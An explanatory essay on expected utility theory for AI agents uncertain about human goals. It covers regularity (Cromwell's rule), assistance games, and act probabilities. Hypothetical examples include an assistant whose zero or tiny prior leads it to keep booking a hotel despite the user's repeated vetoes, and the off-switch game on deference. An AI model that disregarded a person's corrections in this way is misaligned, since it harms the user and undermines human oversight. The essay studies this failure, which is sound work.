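# Assigning Probabilities to Every Outcome and Choice: Expected Utility for AI Systems Uncertain About Their Goals

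## Expected utility when the goal itself is uncertain

Expected utility theory is the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty. It holds that an agent should score each option by the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, and choose the option with the highest score. Economists use it to model consumers and markets, and philosophers debate it as a standard of rationality. AI researchers adopted it as a working definition of intelligence, under which a machine is intelligent to the extent that it picks actions likely to achieve its objective. For decades, designers specified that objective, and the machine was uncertain only about the world. Since about 2016, some researchers have studied machines that are also uncertain about the objective, because people rarely manage to state fully what they want. Such a machine needs to assign probabilities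 to the things its users might want, and those probabilities largely determine whether it will accept correction.

### Acts, states and outcomes

The theory describes a decision in terms of acts, states and outcomes. Acts are what the agent can do. States are features of the world that affect how the act turns out but that the agent cannot control. Outcomes are what the agent ends up with and cares about for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Each outcome gets a utility, a number for how good the walker considers it.

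| Act | Rain (probability 0.6) | No rain (probability 0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | dry but encumbered: 5 | dry but encumbered: 5 | 5 |
| Leave it at home | wet: 0 | dry and free: 10 | 4 |

The expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. In symbols, EU(A) = Σ P(o if A) × U(o), where the sum runs over the outcomes o. The probabilities usually stand for the agent's degrees of confidence. Leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, while taking it has a utility of 5 in any weather, so the walker should take it.

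Expected utility depends on the sizes of the gaps between utilities as well as their order. If the same outcomes have utilities of 4 (encumbered), 2 (wet) and 8 (free), their order is unchanged, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4. Decision theorists measure these gaps with lotteries. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, a traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. She is indifferent between a sure trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, so Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary, so utilities of 0 for Amsterdam, 3/4 for Bangkok and 1 for Cardiff describe her preferences as well as 1, 4 and 5 do.

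John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the best-known reason for averaging in 1944. They considered an agent that can compare any two lotteries, never ranks lotteries in a circle, ignores whatever two lotteries have in common when comparing them, and can find a small enough risk of even the worst outcome worth taking. They proved that such an agent always chooses as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function.

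### Learning from evidence

An agent's prior is the set of probabilities it holds before taking in a piece of evidence, and its posterior is the set it holds afterwards. Under the usual updating rule, called conditioning, an agent that learns evidence E replaces its probability for each hypothesis H with P(H and E) divided by P(E).

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* uses the example of a coin whose chance of landing heads is either 0.4 or 0.6. Suppose the agent initially assigns each possibility a probability of 0.5, and the coin lands heads. Before the toss, the probability that the chance was 0.4 and the coin would land heads was 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The overall probability of heads was 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.5. Dividing 0.2 by 0.5 gives a posterior of 0.4 for the lower chance, down from 0.5. A second head would lower it to about 0.31.

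The rule gives no answer when P(E) is zero, because it would require dividing by zero. A hypothesis that starts with zero probability also keeps zero probability, since P(H and E) can never be larger than P(H). Suppose the coin lands heads nine times in ten, but the agent gave that possibility zero probability. Over a thousand tosses, the agent will not discover this and will only grow more certain that the chance of heads is 0.6. The support of a distribution is the set of possibilities it does not rule out, and conditioning never adds anything to it.

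### A goal the agent does not know

The walker with the umbrella knows how much she minds getting wet, but an AI agent working for somebody else may not know how much that person minds each outcome. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) gives the example of a retailer handling a complaint about a faulty product, a job that companies now give to AI agents. The acts are to refund at once, to refuse, or to ask for the product back. The states include whether the product works and whether the customer is telling the truth, and the outcomes combine money gained or lost with compliance or non-compliance with the returns policy. The agent can use past claims to estimate how often customers lie. But it is also uncertain about the utilities, because it doesn't know how much money the retailer would give up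 to avoid breaking its own policy.

An agent that doesn't know the human's utility function can assign probabilities to hypotheses about what the human wants, just as it does for other unknowns. It then picks the act with the highest expected utility, Σ P(θ) × U(act; θ), where θ ranges over those hypotheses.

Suppose an assistant arranges travel for Alice, who is on a plane and can't be reached. A room next door to her conference is available for only ten more minutes. Booking it is worth 10 to Alice if she cares most about a short walk and −6 if she cares most about the price, while not booking is worth 0 in either case. If the assistant assigns a probability of 0.5 to each, booking has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 6 = 2. This is greater than 0, so the assistant books the room, even though there is an even chance that Alice would dislike the choice.

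If the assistant can learn nothing more, it acts just as it would if it were certain that the room was worth exactly 2. Its uncertainty affects its behaviour once it can receive new evidence. Suppose the assistant finds that Alice took a cheap room across town on her last trip, which it would expect with probability 0.2 if she cares about the walk and 0.8 if she cares about the price. Conditioning on this lowers the probability that she cares about the walk from 0.5 to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 0.2. The expected utility of booking is now 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 6 = −2.8, so the assistant does not book the room. An assistant certain that the room was worth 2 would not revise that value and would still book it.

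This calculation depends on how the utilities under each hypothesis are scaled. A person's preferences fix her utilities only up to the choice of a zero and a unit, so, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, preferences alone give no way to compare one person's utilities with another's. The same problem arises with two hypotheses about one person. Doubling the utilities under "Alice cares about the price" leaves the preferences it describes unchanged, but the original gamble now has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 12 = −1, which reverses the advice. Someone, in practice the designer, has to put the hypotheses on a common scale before the agent can average over them.

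### Assistance games

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turned this idea into a formal model, which researchers now call an assistance game. It has two players, a human and a robot (the literature's word for any AI agent), who act in the same environment and receive the same reward. The human's preferences determine that reward. The human knows these preferences, but the robot starts with only a prior over them and must learn more from what the human does. The robot learns to satisfy the human's desires rather than adopt them. For example, a robot that sees somebody reach for coffee every morning should learn to fetch coffee for that person, not to want coffee itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the robot can play optimally by tracking only the current state of the world and its posterior over the human's preferences.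 However, computing the optimal play is infeasible for most realistic problems because it requires planning over all the beliefs the robot might come to hold.

The human has a reason to teach the robot because both players gain when it learns. In one of the paper's examples, a person makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples. The robot watches and then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. Suppose θ is 0.52. Someone ignoring the robot would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, rather than one of each, worth 1. But a robot that initially considered every value of θ equally likely would infer only that θ is above 0.5, estimate its average as 0.75, and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. By making one of each, the person gives up 0.04 but leads the robot to make 50 of each, worth 50.

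Developers of today's language models mostly use reinforcement learning from human feedback instead, in which people compare or rate a model's outputs and training pushes the model towards outputs that people approve of. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, argue that judging outputs one at a time tends to miss their later effects. Benavoli and colleagues object that standard machine-learning models return a single best guess about what people prefer, whereas an agent that is to stay under human supervision needs to represent how unsure it is.

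### Three separate requirements

The examples so far took the probabilities as given. In a real design, someone has to decide which things get a probability and which values are allowed, and three different requirements are easy to confuse. Completeness requires that every outcome have a probability. Regularity, also called Cromwell's rule, requires that the probability be above zero for everything possible. The requirement of act probabilities is that the agent also assign a probability to its performing each option it is still considering.

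All three bear on deference, which here means proposing an action and letting the human approve or veto it. An agent that maximises expected utility defers only if it expects more utility from deferring than from not deferring. That expectation depends on the probability it assigns to being wrong about what the human wants. Researchers study this dependence in the off-switch game, a model in which an AI agent can act, switch itself off or defer to a human.

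Return to Alice, and add a possibility that her assistant's designer never thought of: a man who has been harassing her works at the hotel, and booking it would be worth −1,000. If the assistant has no number for this, completeness fails, and strictly speaking booking has no expected utility at all. Some philosophers accept such gaps. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bruno de Finetti and Richard Jeffrey required only that an agent could fill its gaps without changing the numbers it already has. Software is less forgiving. A program that sums over a list of hypotheses gives no weight to whatever is missing from the list, so a gap in the designer's thinking turns into a zero in the machine's calculation. A designer who wants to avoid this can add a catch-all hypothesis, "Alice wants something not listed here", but must then decide how good or bad booking would be if it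 were true. (Decision theorists also use "completeness" for the demand that an agent be able to compare any two options. That is a demand on preferences, and an agent can meet it or fail it whatever its probabilities are.)

Suppose the designer thinks of the harasser but assigns that hypothesis a probability of zero. Completeness then holds but regularity fails, and booking still scores 2. If the probability is instead 0.01, with the remaining 0.99 split evenly between the two original hypotheses, booking scores 4.95 − 2.97 − 10 = −8.02. The choice between zero and 0.01 matters more if Alice vetoes the booking. An assistant that started at 0.01 can begin to suspect something serious, whereas one that started at zero will attribute the veto to the price, however often she repeats it. An agent can also satisfy regularity without being complete, because regularity restricts only the probabilities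 the agent has.

Evidence can also have a probability of zero. The robot in the paperclip example expects the person always to make the best choice for herself, and making one of each is as good as the alternatives only if θ is exactly one half. Because the robot spreads its probability evenly over a continuous range, it gives that value, and therefore that choice, a probability of zero. If the person makes one of each, conditioning is undefined, and the robot needs an extra rule to reach the natural conclusion that θ is one half.

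A probability above zero for the right goal may still be too small to help. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac describe a robot that helps a person build one of two shapes out of blocks. For the shape the person wants, the next block must go at the side; for the other shape, it can go at the side or on top. The robot assumes that the person builds as if alone. When it sees a block go at the side, it raises its probability for the right shape from b to at most 2b / (1 + b). A starting probability of 0.3 therefore rises to at most about 0.46, but the robot would change its plan only at one half. A block on top would make it more confident in the wrong shape. If the robot begins with more than two thirds of its probability on the wrong shape, it completes that shape whatever the person does. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac fix this without changing the robot's starting probabilities. Their robot expects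 people to choose their moves partly as signals, so it can treat a block at the side as clear evidence of which shape the person wants.

Assigning probabilities to acts raises a different issue, because the agent would be assigning them to its own choices. In Leonard Savage's 1954 theory, only states have probabilities. An act is a rule that assigns an outcome to each state, and the agent needs no view on whether it will perform the act. In Jeffrey's theory, "the assistant books the room" is a proposition with its own probability, and the probability of an outcome given the act is P(act and outcome) divided by P(act). Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi objected that an agent freely deciding what to do should have no probability for its own choice. If they are right, Jeffrey's ratio is undefined.

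Suppose training has left a deferential assistant certain that it will always ask before booking. On Jeffrey's theory, booking without asking then has probability zero, so it is not ranked and the assistant cannot work out whether asking is better. Savage's theory allows the comparison, but the designer must find states whose probabilities do not vary with the act. Alice's preferences meet this condition, but her veto does not because it depends on what the assistant proposes.

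## Should every possible outcome get a probability above zero?

Regularity requires P(X) > 0 for every possible X, whereas the standard axioms require only P(X) ≥ 0. Regularity therefore lets an agent give probability 1 only to what could not be false. Dennis Lindley named the requirement Cromwell's rule after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 begged the Church of Scotland to "think it possible you may be mistaken".

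### What counts as possible

How much regularity requires depends on what "possible" means. The philosopher Abner Shimony meant logically possible, and David Lewis meant true in some metaphysically possible world. Both versions are very demanding. As Hájek points out in *Staying Regular?*, "Clinton is the number 17" breaks no law of logic, but nobody needs to give it a probability above zero. Tang adds in *Regularity Reformulated* that a person may reasonably be certain that she exists, even though she might never have been born.

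Robert Stalnaker counted as possible whatever is compatible with what the agent knows. Tang objects that this allows too much certainty. Someone who knows that no asteroid hit the Earth in 400 BCE could then assign that claim a probability of 1, although the evidence for it is hardly conclusive. *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences* (Easwaran 2014) avoids the problem by counting as possible anything the agent is not certain is false. If Alice's travel assistant believes, but is not certain, that nobody at the hotel wishes her harm, regularity in this sense requires it to assign a positive probability to somebody there wishing her harm. Easwaran and Hájek both argue about this version. It is the hardest to dismiss, and if it fails, the more demanding versions fail too.

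### The case for regularity

The most familiar argument is about learning. Lewis and Brian Skyrms both gave it in 1980, and Easwaran sets out its premises roughly like this:

1. An agent changes its probabilities only by conditioning on what it learns.
2. P(H given E) is the usual ratio, P(H and E) / P(E), so it is zero or undefined if P(H) is zero.
3. For any H that a reasonable agent counts as possible, some evidence would make the agent confident of H.

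If all three are true, a reasonable agent never gives probability zero to something it counts as possible.

Easwaran rejects the ratio in the second premise. Suppose a dart lands at random on the line from 0 to 1. The probability that it lands exactly on ½, given that it lands exactly on ½, is 1, but the ratio is 0/0. Karl Popper proposed in 1955 that conditional probabilities are basic, so agents don't have to calculate them from unconditional ones. His axioms keep the multiplication rule, P(H given E) × P(E) = P(H and E), and a value of 1 satisfies it here because both sides are zero. On this account an agent can recover from a zero, but only by learning something that itself had probability zero. Easwaran thinks that is enough, because if agents can't learn such things, as seems likely for infinitely precise measurements, it isn't unreasonable never to come to believe them.

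This is persuasive for darts but much less so for the man who has been harassing Alice. The assistant gave her vetoes some positive probability in advance, since she might also veto a hotel for its price. Whenever P(E) is positive, Popper's rule agrees with the ratio, so if the assistant starts by giving the harasser probability zero, her vetoes can't raise it. Alice could easily provide evidence about him by sending a message that names him, but the assistant would have to attribute it to a mistake or a joke.

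In 1955, John Kemeny and Shimony published a betting argument that extends the older Dutch book argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* traces the older argument to Frank Ramsey. In it, an agent whose numbers break the probability axioms will regard a set of bets as fair even though together they lose money whatever happens. Kemeny and Shimony also wanted agents to avoid any bet that they might lose and cannot win.

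They assumed that an agent will buy or sell a bet on X at a price of P(X) times the stake. Suppose that X is possible but P(X) is zero. The agent then regards $0 as a fair price for a bet that pays $1 if X is true, so it will sell that bet for nothing. It loses $1 if X is true and gains nothing if X is false. *On Falling Short of Strict Coherence* (1968) records that Kemeny called the avoidance of such bets "strict fairness" and Shimony called it "coherence". It is now known as "strict coherence".

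An agent's probabilities can imply a zero even if none of them is zero. *The Dutch Book Argument for Regularity*, a blog post, considers an agent with only two probabilities, which are equal. Suppose it assigns 0.5 to rain tomorrow and 0.5 to rain and heat together. For £5 each, it will sell a bet that pays £10 if it rains and buy a bet that pays £10 if it is both rainy and hot. With both bets, it breaks even if the day is dry or if it is rainy and hot, but loses £10 if the day is rainy and cool. The two equal probabilities imply that rain without heat has probability zero, and a designer who only searched the agent's stored probabilities for zeros would miss this.

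Easwaran replies that an agent need only favour bets priced better than P(X) times the stake. At exactly that price, its choice can depend on something else. The older Dutch book argument still works under this weaker rule, because a bookmaker who is sure to win a pound can give back a few pence to make each bet attractive, but the Kemeny–Shimony argument fails because its bet works only at a price of exactly zero. An agent that keeps a separate record of what is possible can see that selling the bet for nothing could only hurt it, and decline.

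Hájek has a similar example with no bookmaker. One option pays a million dollars if the dart lands exactly on ½ and nothing otherwise, while the other always pays nothing. Both have an expected utility of zero. But the first option is better if the dart lands on ½ and just as good if it doesn't, so decision theorists say it dominates the second. A defender of regularity would object to giving the dart zero probability of landing on ½, but Hájek thinks expected utility theory needs revising.

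An agent could break ties by choosing the dominant option, which deals with both the bet and the dart, but exact ties are rare. Suppose Alice's assistant must choose between two hotels that are alike except that the harasser works at one of them, which makes that hotel worse by 1,000. An assistant that gives probability zero to his working there, but breaks ties by dominance, will choose the other hotel. Now suppose the other hotel is worse by 0.01 because its lobby is draughty. The assistant no longer sees a tie, so it sends Alice to the harasser's hotel to avoid the draught. It would have avoided this mistake if it had given his working there any probability above one in 100,000.

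Some people probably accept regularity for the simpler reason that a possible outcome seems more likely than an impossible one, so it should get a higher probability. Easwaran answers that the comparison need not depend on probabilities alone. An agent can also count X as more likely than Y when X is true in every possibility where Y is true and in some others. The dart's landing on ½ is then more likely than a contradiction, even though both have probability zero. Thong (2025), in *Not staying regular?*, found a limit to this kind of answer by considering two ways of ranking the events in a lottery over all the natural numbers by likelihood. Each ranking seems open to a rational agent. If both are rational, at least one of three things must be wrong: real-valued probabilities, comparisons based on numbers and set relations, or a plausible principle linking those comparisons to conditional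 probabilities.

### More outcomes than numbers

A dart can land on uncountably many points, so no list, even an infinite one, could include them all. These points cannot all have positive real probabilities. At most one point can have a probability above 1/2, at most two above 1/3, and in general fewer than n above 1/n, since otherwise the total would exceed 1. Every positive number is greater than 1/n for some n, so one could list all the points with positive probability by going through these finite groups in turn. That list would leave out nearly all of the dartboard. The argument does not assume that every point is equally likely.

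Easwaran notes that physical constants raise the same problem as darts. A scientist who has narrowed a constant to some range has not ruled out any exact value within it, but almost all of those values must have probability zero. The robot in the paperclip example faced the same problem when it spread its probability evenly over every value of θ between 0 and 1.

Skyrms and Lewis proposed to preserve regularity by allowing more numbers as probabilities. In the 1960s the mathematician Abraham Robinson constructed the hyperreals, which contain the ordinary real numbers along with infinitesimals, numbers greater than zero but smaller than 1/n for every whole number n. They follow the usual rules of arithmetic. Allen Bernstein and Frank Wattenberg showed in 1969 that every point on the line from 0 to 1 can have the same infinitesimal probability, ε. Hájek's first option then has an expected utility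 of a million times ε, which is greater than zero. Conditioning on the dart's landing on ½ also works, because ε/ε is 1.

This remedy conflicts with a standard axiom of probability, which says that the probabilities of a countable infinity of mutually exclusive outcomes add up to the probability that one of them happens. A countable infinity of infinitesimals generally has no well-defined sum, as *More Trouble for Regular Probabilities* explains, so the axiom must be dropped or revised. *Infinitesimal Probabilities* (Benci, Horsten and Wenmackers, 2016) defends a theory that combines regularity with what it calls perfect additivity.

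Hájek also doubts that adding more numbers will always preserve regularity. If hyperreal probabilities can give every point on the real line a positive chance of being hit by a dart, he can replace the target with a line of hyperreals, whose points will again be too many or too finely packed. He calls this an "arms race". *Totality, Regularity, and Cardinality in Probability Theory* (Mancosu and Massas, 2023) proves that if there are at least as many outcomes as available probability values, no regular assignment can give every set of outcomes a probability. But a defender of regularity can choose the numbers after seeing the problem, as Thomas Hofweber recommends. He proved that for any infinite set of outcomes, some system of hyperreals is large enough. So regularity can be preserved in every problem, but not with the same number system for all of them.

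Easwaran objects on different grounds, arguing that infinitesimals are too finely graded to describe a physical agent's state of mind. An agent's probabilities presumably depend on physical facts, and as far as anyone knows, real numbers are enough to describe those facts. Proving that any function leads from real numbers to infinitesimal hyperreals requires the axiom of choice, which asserts that certain sets exist without giving a way to construct them. He concludes that nothing about a brain or a computer could make one infinitesimal, rather than another, the agent's probability for hitting ½. His objection is specifically to Robinson's hyperreals, and he allows that simpler systems might do better.

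### An endless run of heads

Timothy Williamson argued in 2007 that even a number system with plenty of infinitesimals cannot give every possible outcome a probability above zero. He imagined a fair coin tossed once a second forever. Let A be the event that every toss lands heads, and B the event that every toss after the first lands heads.

1. A happens exactly when the first toss lands heads and B happens. The tosses are independent, so P(A) = ½ × P(B).
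2. A and B are both endless runs of heads from a fair coin, and B's run merely starts one second later. So P(A) = P(B).
3. It follows that P(A) = ½ × P(A), and only zero equals half of itself.

Infinitesimals obey the same arithmetic, so they don't help. An endless run of heads is possible, yet its probability must be exactly zero.

Howson (2016), in *Regularity and infinitely tossed coins*, rejects the second step. Treated as a set of complete histories, A contains only the history in which every toss lands heads. B contains two histories, because the first toss could have landed either way. If every history has probability ε, then P(A) is ε and P(B) is 2ε, which is consistent with the first step. Howson accepts one drawback, which is that moving an event one toss along an endless sequence can change its probability when infinitesimals are used, whereas in standard probability theory it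 never does. He doubts that this will bother mathematicians, who mostly use infinitesimals as an aid to calculation.

Parker (2018), in *Symmetry arguments against regular probability*, replies that Williamson was comparing two physical events, whereas Howson compares the sets that represent them in a model. If the laws of physics are the same at all times, and an event's chance depends only on those laws and on local circumstances, then the two runs have the same chance. Williamson illustrated this with a second, identical coin, which is first tossed at the same moment as the first coin's second toss and then alongside it from then on. To keep the probabilities positive, one must hold either that the coins differ in their chance of landing heads forever because one was tossed once before, or that the chance depends on when the tossing starts.

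The same problem arises in another of Parker's examples, which needs only one spin of a pointer rather than an endless series of coin tosses. The pointer spins on a circle with an infinite sequence of marks, each one radian further round than the last. No two marks coincide, because no whole number of radians makes a whole number of turns. Rotating the set by one radian moves each mark to the next, so the result is the original set without its first mark. If the spin is perfectly fair, rotation cannot change a set's probability, so the first mark must have probability zero. Parker concedes that the argument assumes a perfectly symmetrical spin is possible, which a defender of regularity could deny.

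Howson's assignment of probabilities is consistent, and Parker does not show otherwise. But Parker's reading of Williamson seems right. On that reading, anyone who insists on regularity (giving every possible outcome a probability above zero) for endless coin tosses and perfect spinners has to give up symmetries that physicists normally take for granted.

Easwaran and Hájek both conclude that rational agents may assign zero to things they count as possible, but they disagree about how much this matters. Easwaran thinks ordinary probabilities are adequate if one also uses the set of possibilities and the accompanying conditional probabilities. Hájek thinks that assigning zero to possibilities undermines the standard accounts of conditional probability, learning, independence and choice, and he would rebuild the first three on Popper's approach. He also holds that an agent may have no probability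 at all for some possibilities, perhaps including its own free choices. His *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be* proved that every assignment of probabilities has uncountably many trouble spots, where a genuine possibility gets zero, an infinitesimal, a vague value or no value.

### Finite machines

All of these objections need infinitely many outcomes. An assistant that chooses among twelve hypotheses about what Alice wants has no such excuse. For a finite language, as Easwaran reports, Kemeny showed that the strictly coherent probability functions are the ones that give every complete description of the world a positive number, with the numbers adding up to 1. A designer can always find such numbers. The arguments in favour of regularity, meanwhile, are at their strongest here, because the evidence is ordinary evidence and the neglected possibilities are ordinary possibilities. (Whether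 the list contains what Alice really wants is a further problem.)

Kemeny also described how an agent could handle possibilities to which it has given probability zero. It keeps several probability distributions in order, and uses a later one only when the evidence has probability zero under all the earlier ones. Alice's assistant might divide its first distribution between "she cares about the walk" and "she cares about the price", and put the harasser in its second. This works if the assistant sees something that neither of the first two hypotheses allows. But a person who cares about the price will sometimes veto a hotel, so the assistant keeps using the first distribution however many vetoes it sees, and never considers the harasser. Giving him a small positive probability in the first distribution is simpler and works better.

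Regularity needs some adjustment when a machine reasons about a continuous quantity. The paperclip robot can give every exact value of θ zero probability and still learn, as long as every interval, however narrow, has a positive probability. It can then become confident that θ lies between 0.519 and 0.521. A prior spread evenly from 0.6 to 1 would prevent this, because it rules out an entire interval around the true value, 0.52.

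Rounding can also create zeros that no designer chose. In the usual 64-bit format for numbers, 1 − 10⁻³⁰ rounds to exactly 1, so a program that stores only the probability of its favoured hypothesis will give the alternative a probability of zero. Small enough numbers also round to zero. A probability that starts at 10⁻³⁰ and falls tenfold with each of 300 observations ends up at zero, and later evidence for the hypothesis cannot raise it. Programmers avoid this by storing logarithms of probabilities.

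### How long a tiny prior takes to recover

As with the block-building robot, a positive probability can still be too small to help. The time an agent takes to recover is easiest to work out with odds, the probability that a hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false. When the agent conditions on an observation, it multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

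Suppose the assistant assigns a prior probability of one in 10³⁰ to the harasser working at the hotel, and each observation is ten times more probable if he does. The odds start at almost exactly 10⁻³⁰, and after n independent observations they are 10ⁿ⁻³⁰. The probability is still only one in ten billion after 20 observations and about 0.09 after 29. It reaches 0.5 after 30, when the odds are 1, and about 0.91 after 31.

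A likelihood ratio of 10 is strong evidence, and an agent that learns from people's everyday choices will often have only weaker evidence. This table gives the number of independent observations needed to reach a probability of one half.

| Prior probability | Likelihood ratio 10 | Likelihood ratio 2 | Likelihood ratio 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 100 | 2 | 7 | 49 |
| One in a million | 6 | 20 | 145 |
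| One in 10³⁰ | 30 | 100 | 725 |

The assistant should stop booking the room once the probability that the harasser is there passes about 0.002, well before his presence is as likely as not, because booking is worth 2 on average if he is not there and −1,000 if he is. Reaching that threshold takes 4 observations with a likelihood ratio of 10 from a prior of one in a million, and 28 from a prior of one in 10³⁰. If each observation is a veto and Alice travels once a month, an assistant with the smaller prior will keep proposing the hotel for more than two years.

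Even this assumes that no other hypothesis explains the vetoes equally well. Suppose the assistant gives a probability of one in a thousand to "Alice dislikes this hotel chain", and that this predicts every veto just as strongly as the harasser hypothesis does. Each veto multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, so the harasser hypothesis remains 10²⁷ times less likely than the dislike of the chain. Its probability can never rise above about 10⁻²⁷, however often Alice objects. To make the two equally likely, the assistant would need a different kind of evidence, such as an explanation from Alice, that favours the harasser hypothesis by a factor of about 10²⁷.

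## Probabilities for choices: the agent's own and the human's

Alice's assistant may need probabilities for Alice's choices and perhaps for its own, which cause more trouble. Jeffrey's theory, which philosophers call evidential decision theory, divides by the probability of an act, so it can't rank an act that the assistant is certain it won't perform. Giving every act a probability above zero would avoid dividing by zero, but the assistant shouldn't do this if Spohn and Levi are right that an agent should have no probability for an act it is still considering.

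### Predicting a choice while making it

Levi's slogan for this view is "deliberation crowds out prediction". In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, Rabinowicz distinguishes the weak thesis that an agent never assigns a probability of 0 or 1 to any option it is choosing between from the strong thesis that it assigns these options no probability at all. Jeffrey's ratio would still be defined under the weak thesis, but it is undefined for every act under the strong one.

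Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, accepts the strong thesis but rejects this wording of the weak one. He thinks an option can have probability zero without being ruled out, just as an endless run of heads can. He requires only that the agent not be certain it will reject the option.

The ban covers only the choice at hand. Spohn (1977) discusses the remark "It's very unlikely that I shall wear my shorts outdoors next winter" in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model*. He takes it as a forecast about circumstances, such as the weather or whether somebody will offer him 1,000 marks to do it. He thinks the remark is out of place once he has to decide whether to put the shorts on. Levi lets agents predict their own later choices just as they predict other people's.

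Even so, the strong thesis also affects events that depend on the choice. Suppose the assistant expects Alice to complain with probability 0.6 if it books the room, 0.1 if it doesn't, and 0.3 overall. These numbers fix its probability of booking at (0.3 − 0.1) / (0.6 − 0.1) = 0.4. Spohn accepts that an agent without act probabilities therefore can't have an overall probability for anything its act would make more or less likely.

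Hájek objects in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* that this goes much too far. If he may not assign a probability to his own choice, then he may not assign one to the choice of a twin who will choose exactly as he does. The example is realistic for software, since many copies of one assistant can face the same decision at the same time.

### Bets on one's own choices

Spohn argues that betting prices usually reveal an agent's probabilities but fail to do so for its own acts, because winning the bet becomes a reason to perform the act. The agent's choice then depends on the bet's net gain rather than its odds. In Rabinowicz's example, the agent would prefer act A to the alternative if A brought an extra gain of more than 4. A bet that costs 10 and pays 15 if the agent does A has a net gain of 5, so the agent buys it and does A. A bet that costs 4 and pays 6 offers the same odds but gains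 only 2, so the agent declines it. Because the agent accepts one bet and declines the other at the same odds, it has no probability for A if probabilities are betting rates.

Levi reaches the same conclusion by a different argument. Suppose the assistant prefers booking to not booking and is offered a bet that pays $10 if it books. At any price up to $10, it can accept the bet, book the room and lose nothing. The most it would pay is therefore the full stake, which makes its probability of booking exactly 1. By the weak thesis, not booking is then no longer an option, so a theory of rational choice no longer rules out any of the assistant's options. Levi avoids this result by denying that the assistant has betting rates that also serve as probabilities for its options.

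Rabinowicz objects that being willing to buy the bet and book is different from being willing to buy the bet. A motorist behind a slow vehicle may be glad to change lanes and accelerate, but shouldn't accelerate if he doubts he will change lanes. Levi replies that the agent controls both parts of the combination, so such doubts do not arise.

Hájek's objection is harder to answer, at least when the agent is a machine. An agent needn't be certain that it will choose rationally, and even if it is, it may need time to work out which option is rational. A program built to pick the option with the highest expected utility cannot identify that option until it finishes the calculation.

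Hájek and Rabinowicz both think the problem lies in the bets, not the probabilities. Hájek is confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if he had bet a million dollars on it, he would probably still be awake at 5 a.m. The bet changes the probability it was meant to measure, which hardly shows that he had no probability before. Rabinowicz describes a bet that would not change the agent's motives. The agent agrees to a price without knowing whether it will have to buy or sell the bet, and has no view about which is more likely. If it judges such offers by their worst expected utility, it will accept only when the price divided by the stake equals its probability for the act. Rabinowicz admits that people are almost never this ignorant about a bet, so the method shows that act probabilities make sense but does not give a practical way to measure them.

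### Whether act probabilities do any work

Spohn argues more simply that act probabilities are useless. An agent chooses the act it likes best, however likely it was to do so, and nobody could infer those probabilities from its choices or preferences. Rabinowicz answers that an agent that had good evidence about its choice yesterday shouldn't have to discard it today just because it has started deliberating. The agent could also use the probabilities to spend less time on options it will almost certainly reject.

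James Joyce concedes part of Spohn's point. *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (Liu and Price, 2019) quotes him as saying that it is always a fallacy to reason "I am likely to do this, so I should". He leaves act probabilities out when calculating what acts are worth, but thinks they are needed to explain how a decision leads to an act. On his account, beliefs about one's own decisions are self-fulfilling. As booking comes to look better, the assistant grows more confident that it will decide to book, and this confidence is itself evidence that it will. An agent may therefore ignore its past record when it predicts a choice it regards as free.

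"Always" may be too strong. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) describes Bob, who enjoys acting contrary to predictions, including his own. How much he would enjoy doing something depends on how likely he thinks he is to do it, so he can reasonably consider that probability when deciding what to do.

An agent's probabilities for its own acts matter more when someone else can predict it well. In a well-known story, a man must either stay in Damascus or go to Aleppo, and Death has already chosen where to wait for him by forecasting his choice. Suppose the forecast is right nine times in ten, whichever city the man chooses. If the man's probability of going to Aleppo is x, his probability that Death is waiting in Aleppo is 0.9x + 0.1(1 − x), or 0.1 + 0.8x. When x is 0.8, this is 0.74, so Damascus looks safer. But if he then leans towards Damascus and x falls to 0.2, the probability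 falls to 0.26 and Aleppo looks safer. The cities look equally dangerous only when x is 0.5.

Brian Skyrms based a model of deliberation on this kind of feedback. As *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) explains, the agent uses the probabilities of its own acts as evidence about the world, recalculates its expected utilities, and shifts probability towards the better act. It repeats this until one act has probability 1 or the probabilities stop changing.

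Levi would deny that these are proper decision problems, as he does for Newcomb's problem, a similar puzzle in which a reliable predictor has filled some boxes with money according to what it expects the agent to take. That position is awkward for software, because anyone with a copy of a program can run it to find out what it will do.

### Looking through the question

Hájek finds it odd that onlookers may assign a probability to his choice while he may not, since he has all their evidence and can also notice which way he is leaning. Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, defend the thesis by explaining this asymmetry. They start from what philosophers call transparency, which Richard Moran has analysed in detail. A person who wants to know whether she believes it is raining looks at the weather rather than examining her mind. Likewise, someone who wonders what he is about to do normally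 considers what would be worth doing.

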